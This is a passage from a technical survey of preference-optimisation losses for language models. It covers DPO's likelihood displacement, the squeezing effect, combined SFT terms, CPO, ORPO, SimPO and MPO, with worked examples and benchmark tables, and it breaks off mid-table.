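Entanglement explains how the chosen response can become less likely along with the rejected one, but not which responses gain probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute much of the gain to a property of the softmax. When training pushes down one response, its score falls and every other response's score rises in proportion to that response's current probability. The score of the most likely of these rises most, and the others can lose probability even though their scores have risen.

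For example, suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and one large step, with a learning rate of 1, pushes down the last:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 |

The penalised response's probability fell by less than 0.01, but the most likely response's rose by 0.08, with nearly all of the gain coming from other unpenalised responses. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It lowers the probability of those other responses most when the penalised response was already unlikely. The same step against the response with probability 0.30 would have left the third response at 0.07 instead of 0.06.

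DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, which partly offsets the squeezing effect. At the first token, both responses follow the same prompt, so this upward push and the downward push on the rejected response cancel for every token except the chosen and rejected ones. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different texts, and the pushes no longer fully cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a simple classifier and acknowledge that it is more complicated in a language model.

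Their experiments nevertheless fit the prediction. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and other texts such as random sentences. All of these fell during DPO. But the log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, taken at each position in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen response by less, from −130 to −90.

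The favourite tokens do not necessarily form a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model that puts most of its probability on them will more easily get stuck repeating phrases. They also expect more squeezing from off-policy data, because the trained model would often be unlikely to produce a response written by a person or another model. DPO's weight σ(−m) reduces the push on pairs that the model already separates well, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, reports that the reduction is often too small. SLiC-HF's hinge loss stops pushing entirely once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ.

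Ren and Sutherland propose a remedy that sounds counterproductive: run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected response is then no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push it down. They compared this with the usual SFT on chosen responses alone, using ChatGPT and Claude as judges:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate according to ChatGPT | Win rate according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
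| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected, and better afterwards, though the advantage was much smaller in Claude's evaluation. The method relies on both responses being reasonable answers, which Ren and Sutherland say is often the case. It would be risky for the home-address pair, because the first stage would train the model to disclose the address and DPO would then have to undo that training.

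### Three stages in a toy network

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, followed this process in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were each the best answer to one prompt, four were only ever rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, and the probability moved to the two unseen responses. "3D" refers to a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

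Yan and colleagues explain this by comparing the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response divided by the one for the chosen response is −π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x). If the chosen response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the loss is 500 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability. This imbalance grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, and Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO loses its ability to steer the chosen response.

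This overstates the imbalance. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities always have the same size, βσ(−m), and the extreme ratio appears only because a tiny probability can change very little in absolute terms. The update to the network's parameters does not grow without bound. The later decline of the chosen responses is better explained by the other part of the account, that chosen and rejected responses share tokens and patterns and so become less likely together.

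Results from the toy network also support the prediction about off-policy data. Yan and colleagues simulated on-policy responses by giving them a starting probability of 0.12, and off-policy responses by giving them 0.02. When both responses in each pair were on-policy, the probability of the best answers peaked at about 0.6, and unseen responses received little probability.

### From "No" to "Yes"

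A fall in the chosen response need not do any harm. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see which occurs, they reduced preference training to its simplest form, with one prompt and responses of a single token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

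| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
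| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor indicator of harm. In the fifth row, Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but only because it switched to other spellings of the same word. But when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, tokens with the opposite meaning often became more likely. Researchers had previously attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the initial SFT. None of these is necessary, since it happened with a single training example and token, and also in models that had skipped SFT.

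Razin and colleagues attribute the reversal to how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of the same length, and its score is the inner product of the two. DPO changes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

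Suppose each token's vector has two coordinates: how negative the word is and how plain it is. Let the chosen token "No" be (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" (3, 0), and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points towards plainer and less negative words. The inner product of this direction with "Yes" is 3, with "No" −1 and with "Never" −3. Moving the hidden state in this direction therefore raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the score of "No", though it lowers "Never" more. DPO also adjusts the vector for "No", which raises its score but may not offset the drop. If the rejected token had been "Yes", the difference would have been (4, 0), and both changes would have raised the score of "No".

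### A score for finding harmful pairs

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen response and H_l the sum over the rejected one, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely if g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². It uses hidden states instead of gradients because they take less compute to obtain, requiring only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

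Razin and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in each ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception in all three models. In the groups with low scores, it rose. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested that pairs differing in few characters cause the problem, but ranking pairs by that kind of similarity did not predict the falls.

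The score is biased by response length. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. Selecting pairs by the raw score would favour those with longer chosen responses and could teach the model to write longer responses. Razin and colleagues therefore divide the sums by the lengths of the responses when selecting data.

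### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same reversal could happen in safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as refusing or complying, and refusals were always preferred. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the model refuse.

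Training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models had already been trained for safety, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. The value gap in such a pair is close to zero. Training on it favors one refusal over another, and lowering the probability of the losing refusal also lowers the probability of refusals in general. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses complied.

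They compared three remedies:

- Adding an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss prevented the fall in refusals.
- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusals more than the SFT term did.
- Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided the fall, and the chosen responses became more likely.

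Filtering worked about as well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when it kept more. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses refused or both complied, so a simpler rule that kept only pairs of one refusal and one compliant response might have achieved much of the same benefit. Filtering removes the misleading pairs, whereas the SFT term has to counteract them throughout training. But the evidence for filtering's advantage comes from two small models and one kind of task, with a dataset in which most pairs were misleading. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering also improves general instruction-following.

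The experiment also qualifies the advice to use on-policy data. Sampling from the model reduces squeezing because it avoids pushing down responses that are already unlikely. However, two samples from the same model are often alike, and here they were alike in the way that leads to displacement. The varied responses from other models were off-policy and caused no displacement.

### The push on rejected responses over a whole run

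The squeezing account describes the effect of a single push. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether this effect persists when thousands of pushes combine with the upward pushes on chosen responses. They had the finished model answer new prompts and treated its answers as the endpoint of training. They then used saved versions of the model to measure whether each half of the DPO gradient, the upward push on chosen responses and the downward push on rejected ones, moved the model towards those answers.

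On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used in training, the upward push accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers, and the downward push showed no clear tendency to lead towards them. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the upward push at first led towards the final answers and the downward push led away from them, but later in training they swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a late shift similar to the one in Pythia-2.8B.

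Wang and colleagues argue that the squeezing effect of a single update is a misleading explanation of a whole DPO run. Their result limits that explanation but doesn't refute the measurements of Ren and Sutherland, who found that nearly every continuation except the most likely one became less probable. The two studies measured different things, and Wang and colleagues had tuned their training to be stable. Their findings also give a reason not to remove the downward push entirely, since it may help a model apply preferences to prompts unlike those in its training data.

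Negative updates play a different role again in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues studied PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several fresh samples per prompt against one another. In both, they found that negative updates offset the upward push without steadily moving the model towards any answer, which may keep it exploring alternatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. For DPO, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces squeezing to errors that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply. It proposes changing the optimisation method instead of adding a term to the loss.

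### When the fall is harmless

Models trained with DPO often improve even though the chosen responses become less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found part of the reason by looking at individual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10. One such token can outweigh all the others. If one token in a 200-token response falls by 10 and the other 199 each rise by 0.02, the log-probability of the whole response falls by about 6, even though every other token has become more likely. The model may only prefer a different word at that one point.

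Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. The best RLHF policy lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z(x), a kind of average over everything the reference model might write. A response can be better than the rejected one and still be below that average. If c in the three-response example had a reward of 2 instead of 0, and β were 0.5, the best policy would lower a from 0.45 to 0.33 and raise c from 0.1 to 0.55. Similarly, if both responses in a pair disclose a home address, even the politer one should become less likely. But a pair that compares only a and b contains no information about c, so when DPO moves probability to a better response, it does so because of what the model already favoured.

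A chosen response may be mediocre if it is only the better of two model samples. In the original RLHF experiments, for instance, both responses came from models still in training, and Yuan and colleagues consider it unclear how their probabilities should change. But when the chosen responses are correct solutions to mathematical problems, good code, or the output of a much stronger model that a smaller one is meant to imitate, a fall in their probability makes the model less likely to produce responses worth keeping. Xiao and colleagues link the falling probabilities to weak results on reasoning tasks, and their method sets a positive target, 1/(2β), for the log-probability gain of each chosen response.

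An SFT term likewise raises the probability of the chosen response whether or not the response is good. Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length. In the three-response example, this would hold the combined probability of a and b at 0.9, so a could gain only what b lost and c would stay at 0.1. With an SFT term, a would approach 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their penalty suits data in which the chosen response is merely the better of two, while an SFT term makes more sense when the chosen response is worth imitating, but a preference label alone does not distinguish these cases.

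## Adding a supervised term to DPO, and losses without a reference model

The clearest evidence for adding an SFT term to DPO comes from problems with a correct answer, where the chosen response is plainly worth imitating. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM8K, a dataset with about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, each with reasoning steps and a final answer. The researchers then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs. Nobody checked the reasoning itself. The loss for one pair is

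L = −log σ(m) − α × log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which uses summed log-probabilities. The second is the SFT term, which Pang and colleagues average over the tokens of the chosen response. If the refusal in the home-address pair has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −38, the averaged SFT term is 0.95, while a summed one would be 38. The same α can therefore give the SFT term a very different weight in a paper that sums it. Pang and colleagues tried α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with β at 0.1.

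They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
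| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The combined loss did best on all three tasks, but the contributions of SFT and DPO varied. On MATH, most of the gain came from SFT, and DPO alone gave no improvement. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone gained 5 points, SFT alone 2, and the combined loss 7. On GSM8K, SFT alone gained 9.6 points, DPO alone 6.2, and the combined loss 17.5. Running SFT first and then DPO did worse than the combined loss on all three tasks.

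Likelihood displacement explains part of this. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, especially in the model that had already been through SFT, while adding the SFT term to the loss made them more likely. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, however, plain DPO left their likelihood roughly unchanged, and on MATH it still failed. The SFT term seems to have helped there by teaching the model correct solutions, and not only by preventing a fall in their likelihood. The contrastive term also mattered, because when Pang and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen solutions alone, the likelihood of the rejected ones rose almost as much.

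Further rounds, each with fresh samples from the latest model, raised the GSM8K score to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Using twice as many pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, so most of the later improvement came from the new samples. Pang and colleagues did not run plain DPO for several rounds, so their results do not show how much of the final score depends on the SFT term. They note that their responses came mostly from the model in training, and that they do not know whether the term is necessary for off-policy data. They also note that they did not test open-ended instructions, where no answer is clearly the best.

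### DPO-Positive: a penalty that switches on and off

An SFT term keeps pushing the chosen response up even after its probability has risen well above the reference model's. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes only when the probability has fallen below that level. Their motivating case, as Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) recount in *SimPO*, was arithmetic, where the chosen and rejected responses may differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write the loss as

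L = −log σ(m − λ × max(0, −r_w)), where r_w = β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)]

Here r_w is the chosen response's share of the reward margin, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the home-address pair, the refusal starts at a log-probability of −40 and the address at −35. Plain DPO gives the same loss of 0.26 whether training moves the refusal to −38 and the address to −45, or the refusal to −42 and the address to −49. With DPO-Positive, the loss stays at 0.26 in the first case, because r_w is 0.2 and there is no penalty. In the second case the refusal has become less likely and r_w is −0.2, so with λ at 5 the penalty is 1 and the loss rises to 0.60.

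But the penalty is inside the sigmoid, where a large enough margin can cancel it. If the refusal stays at −42 and the address falls to −100, m is 6.3, the penalty is still 1, and the loss is only 0.005. Cho and colleagues make the general objection that the loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen response has any probability above zero. A separate SFT term does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the rejected response's probability.

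The objection is about where training could end, but the penalty still makes the chosen response's probability less likely to fall during training. While the penalty is active, each step pushes the chosen response up 1 + λ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, with ‖g_w‖² at 4 and g_w · g_l at 5, the chosen response lost 1 unit. With an active penalty and λ at 5, the same step raises it by 19 units, before allowing for the change in the sigmoid weight. Once the chosen response is back at its reference level, the penalty disappears and the loss is DPO again. DPO-Positive therefore tends to keep the chosen response near its original probability, while an SFT term pushes it higher.

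Cho and colleagues propose to limit the reward for suppressing the rejected response instead. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces π(y_l | x) in the DPO loss with a mixture of the current and reference models:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λ π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x), with λ between 0 and 1

The mixture's probability for the rejected response never falls below (1 − λ) times the reference model's, however unlikely the response becomes under the trained model. Eventually, the loss can only be lowered by making the chosen response more likely. For a single pair, they prove that the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1. They also prove that, if every training step lowers the loss, the chosen response's probability never falls below 1 − λ times its starting value. With λ at 0.5, its log-probability could fall by at most 0.69. The guarantee is weaker in practice because training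 on many pairs at once does not lower every pair's loss at every step.

### CPO: dropping the reference model

DPO has to run two models on every response, the one in training and its frozen reference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, removed the second by treating the reference model as if it gave every response the same probability. The two reference terms in the margin then cancel, and with an SFT term the loss becomes

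L_CPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)) − log π(y_w | x)

Dropping the reference model halves the memory for model weights and the computation in each forward pass. The SFT term is written as a sum over tokens, and α is fixed at 1. Xu and colleagues also argue for the loss theoretically. If the reference were an ideal model that gave the chosen response a probability of 1, the DPO loss would be at most CPO's contrastive term plus a constant, so lowering that term would limit the DPO loss. The experiments are more persuasive than this argument, which is weak because imitating the chosen responses would be enough to reach such an ideal model.

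Xu and colleagues developed CPO for machine translation, where they doubted that human translations were good enough to imitate. One of their two automatic scoring models preferred the output of ALMA-13B, their starting model, to the human translation in 73% of the sentences translated into English. For each source sentence they therefore collected three versions, by a human translator, GPT-4 and ALMA. They took the one with the highest average score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. The dataset covered translation between English and five other languages and had about 22,000 pairs, including a small number that people had labelled. The table shows average scores from the two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET:

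| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 / 92.76 | 81.50 / 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 / 92.54 | 81.99 / 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 / 92.25 | 81.36 / 86.58 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 84.74 / 93.53 | 82.42 / 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 / 94.05 | 82.43 / 89.11 |

In translation from English, SFT and DPO each made the model slightly worse, but combining them made it clearly better. Adding an SFT term to ordinary DPO produced most of CPO's advantage, so the main benefit came from the SFT term rather than from dropping the reference model. Scores also fell when Xu and colleagues removed either term from the CPO loss. CPO's translations from English scored higher than those of the GPT-4 version of late 2023, at 83.83 and 93.23, and its translations into English scored slightly lower.

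Xu and colleagues used the same two models to select the training pairs and score the results, so the improvement could partly reflect those models' biases. To check this, they trained on pairs selected by only one of the models, and scores from the other improved about as much. BLEURT, a third measure of a different kind, also rose. Bilingual raters then scored 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. CPO's translations averaged 5.16 and the starting model's 4.86. CPO won 37.5% of the comparisons, lost 22.2% and tied the rest. The improvement is real, but smaller than a win rate without ties would suggest.

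Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the rejected responses with copies of the chosen translations in which they had deleted and swapped words at random. The KIWI-XXL score for translation from English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13, close to the starting model's 82.66. A model that already writes fluent sentences learns little from being trained to avoid scrambled ones, and more from a rejected translation with a subtle omission.

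CPO is still used for translation. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses the same loss, including its SFT term, to train models that can translate a sentence with or without its surrounding text.

### ORPO: one stage from the base model

Developers usually run SFT first and then preference training. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged the two into a single stage that starts from a model with no fine-tuning. They first ran SFT on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and found, as Pang and colleagues did, that the rejected responses also became more likely. They concluded that SFT needs only a mild penalty on the rejected response, and based that penalty on odds.

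Let P be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which is the exponential of its average log-probability per token. The odds of the response are P / (1 − P). The loss is

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w | x) + λ × { −log σ(log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)]) }

Hong and colleagues average the SFT term over tokens and put a weight λ on the contrastive term, rather than a weight α on the SFT term. A λ of 0.1 therefore corresponds to an α of 10, apart from the overall scale of the loss.

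Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one. Their odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the odds ratio is 0.67. The sigmoid of its logarithm is 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.4, so the contrastive term is −log 0.4 = 0.92. The SFT term is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of training:

| | P of chosen | P of rejected | SFT term | Contrastive term | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
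|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Both fall | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.23 |

With λ at 0.1, a fall in the likelihood of both responses raises the total loss above its starting value. With λ at 1, the same fall lowers the loss, so the SFT term no longer rules out likelihood displacement. Hong and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Mistral 7B. At 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, their likelihoods diverged, and at 1, both became less likely. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of short conversations, the model trained with λ at 1 was worse than the one at 0.1 at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at role-play and questions about science and the humanities.

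The loss uses the ratio of the odds rather than the ratio of the probabilities because odds spread further apart for the same probabilities, so the model needs less separation to achieve a low loss. If P is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the probability ratio is 2 but the odds ratio is 6. To reach 6 with a probability ratio, the model would have to lower P for the rejected response to 0.13. In an ablation on UltraFeedback, the average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly dropped below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio it did so only after the model had begun to overfit. The difference matters only when P is fairly high, because the odds of a small probability are nearly equal to the probability.

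Hong and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge their answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO won 11.3% of the time, or 12.2% with a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr β, the same base model after SFT and plain DPO, won 11.0%. The gap was larger for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), which won 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT followed by DPO. That baseline may have been weak. The same SFT and DPO recipe made Llama-2 7B produce output that they could not evaluate, although other developers have successfully trained models of this size with DPO.

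The results of the smaller experiments were less one-sided. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's output above DPO's 42% of the time for a model with 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. ORPO's answers to different prompts varied more than DPO's, but its answers to the same prompt were more alike. This similarity may be harmless for requests with one acceptable answer, but it could narrow the range of views a model expresses on questions where people reasonably disagree.

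### What happens when SimPO gets an SFT term

Meng and colleagues compared these losses on equal terms, with separate tuning for each. Their own method, SimPO, also works without a reference model, but its standard form has no SFT term:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β / |y_w|) × log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) × log π(y_l | x) − γ)

SimPO compares average log-probabilities, as RRHF does, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response has to lead. Without averaging, its contrastive term resembles CPO's. Removing the averaging lowered the Mistral-Base model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, as its answers became long and repetitive. Averaging therefore helps prevent degenerate text in SimPO, as the SFT term does in CPO.

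The table gives results for two of the four starting models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, and the GSM8K figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, GSM8K | Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 21.8 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
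| CPO | 9.8 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 42.2 | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.2 | 44.7 | 50.7 |

The two losses with an SFT term, CPO and ORPO, generally preserved or improved mathematical ability but gained less in conversation, while DPO and SimPO gained more in conversation but lost mathematical ability. On Mistral-Instruct, however, DPO left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 40.3%, while ORPO lowered it from 40.5% to 36.9%. CPO also did better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. It beat SimPO there in one setting, but its answers were about 50% longer and the test did not adjust for length.

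The losses in these comparisons differ in several ways, so Meng and colleagues added an SFT term on the chosen response to SimPO, using Llama-3-Instruct and preference data labelled by a stronger reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, closer to the model's 68.7% before preference training. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 63.9% to 60.5%. Meng and colleagues do not state the SFT weight, and a different weight might have given a better trade-off between these scores.

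The chosen responses in this experiment were the best of five samples from the starting model. Imitating them pulls the model towards text it could already write, which may explain why it kept its arithmetic ability but improved less in conversation. In Pang's experiments the chosen responses also came from the model, but they were worth imitating because they reached the right answer.

A smaller learning rate, meaning smaller training steps, had a similar effect without any change to the loss. Halving it lowered the SimPO model's AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.6% but raised its score on a different version of the GSM8K test from 57.4% to 77.0%, close to the original 78.5%. By these figures, the smaller steps recovered about nine-tenths of the lost mathematical ability and the SFT term about two-thirds, although the two versions of the test are not strictly comparable. The smaller steps also reduced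 the conversation score less. An SFT term that appears to protect a model's abilities may therefore only be compensating for a learning rate that is too high. With Gemma 2, another starting model, SimPO did not damage mathematical ability, and the learning rate made little difference.

### Mixed preference optimization and a comparison of the designs

Mixed preference optimization (MPO), introduced in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), supplements the comparison within a pair with a judgement of each response on its own. Its loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

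L_MPO = w_p × contrastive term + w_q × quality term + w_g × SFT term

The quality term trains the model to treat the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad in absolute terms, and the SFT term trains it to write the chosen response. The method is for models that process images as well as text. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (2025) summarises the two automatic procedures that produce the method's preference data. When a question has a known answer, a correct response is chosen and an incorrect one is rejected. Otherwise, the model continues a cut-off response without seeing the image, and this continuation, which often contains invented details, becomes the rejected response.

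The designs differ mainly in these respects:

| Design | Reference model needed | Target of the SFT term | Settings besides β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an SFT term | Yes | Chosen response, averaged over tokens in Pang's version | α |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | No separate term; a penalty applies if the chosen response falls below its reference probability | Penalty weight λ |
| CPO | No | Chosen response, summed over tokens | None, with α fixed at 1 |
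| ORPO | No | Chosen response, averaged over tokens | Contrastive weight λ; no β |
| SimPO | No | None, or the chosen response in the variant | Margin γ, and α in the variant |
| MPO | Yes | Chosen response | Weights of the three terms |

### Which released models use a combined loss

Meta's technical report on Llama 3 (2024) describes the best-known case, in which the developers trained with DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen responses (α = 0.2, β = 0.1), citing Pang and colleagues for the idea. They added the term to preserve the format of the responses and to keep the chosen ones from becoming less likely. They also excluded formatting tokens from the loss. These tokens occur in both the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO would push their probability up and down at once, which the developers linked to answers that repeated themselves or stopped abruptly.

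Nvidia did the same with Nemotron-4 340B, also in 2024, and Cho and colleagues credit its report, among others, with the combination. Nvidia's researchers had seen the likelihood of chosen responses drop under DPO even when the responses were good. They added a weighted SFT term partly because their preference data did not come from the model being trained, a case Pang and colleagues had left open. After DPO, they ran several rounds of a related method, again with an SFT term. This method's contrastive term trains the model toward a gap between the two responses that matches the difference in their reward-model scores.

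The InternVL series brought combined losses to models that process images. InternVL2-8B-MPO roughly matched a version ten times its size on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that adding an MPO stage raised the average score across seven reasoning benchmarks for all seven models tested, from 0.5 points for the model with 1 billion parameters to 4.5 points for the one with 38 billion. The gains varied by benchmark, and the largest model's score rose from 35.2 to 43.1 on MathVision but stayed at 72.2 on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. Because the comparison is between models with and without the whole stage, it cannot separate the effect of the SFT term from the effects of the other two terms or the additional data.

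Other developers left out the SFT term. Zephyr was trained with SFT and then plain DPO. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with a length-normalised DPO loss, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) also used DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) alternated SFT with GRPO and did not use DPO. Developers of large open models have used combined losses as one option among several, and their reports rarely include the comparison that would show whether the SFT term was necessary. Pang and colleagues found the term especially useful for mathematics, but developers have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning for such tasks, since it can use the same automatic check of the final answer to reward new samples throughout training.

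## How the two terms share the gradient

The effect of the SFT weight α depends on how strong the SFT push is next to the contrastive push, and the gradient of the loss shows both. For DPO with an SFT term on the chosen response, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m) − α log π(y_w | x)

The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). Raising log π(y_w | x) by one unit raises m by β, and raising log π(y_l | x) by one unit lowers m by β. The SFT term adds a constant slope of −α for the chosen response and nothing for the rejected one. A training step moves against the slope, so it changes the parameters in the direction

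[β σ(−m) + α] × g_w − β σ(−m) × g_l

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The push up on the chosen response has weight βσ(−m) + α, and the push down on the rejected one has weight βσ(−m). As the margin grows, σ(−m) shrinks towards zero and the contrastive part fades. The SFT part does not.

If the loss averages the SFT term over the tokens of the chosen response, α / |y_w| replaces α in this formula. The table shows how much difference that makes when β is 0.1 and the chosen response has 200 tokens:

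| Margin m | Contrastive weight | SFT weight, summed, α = 1 | SFT weight, averaged, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
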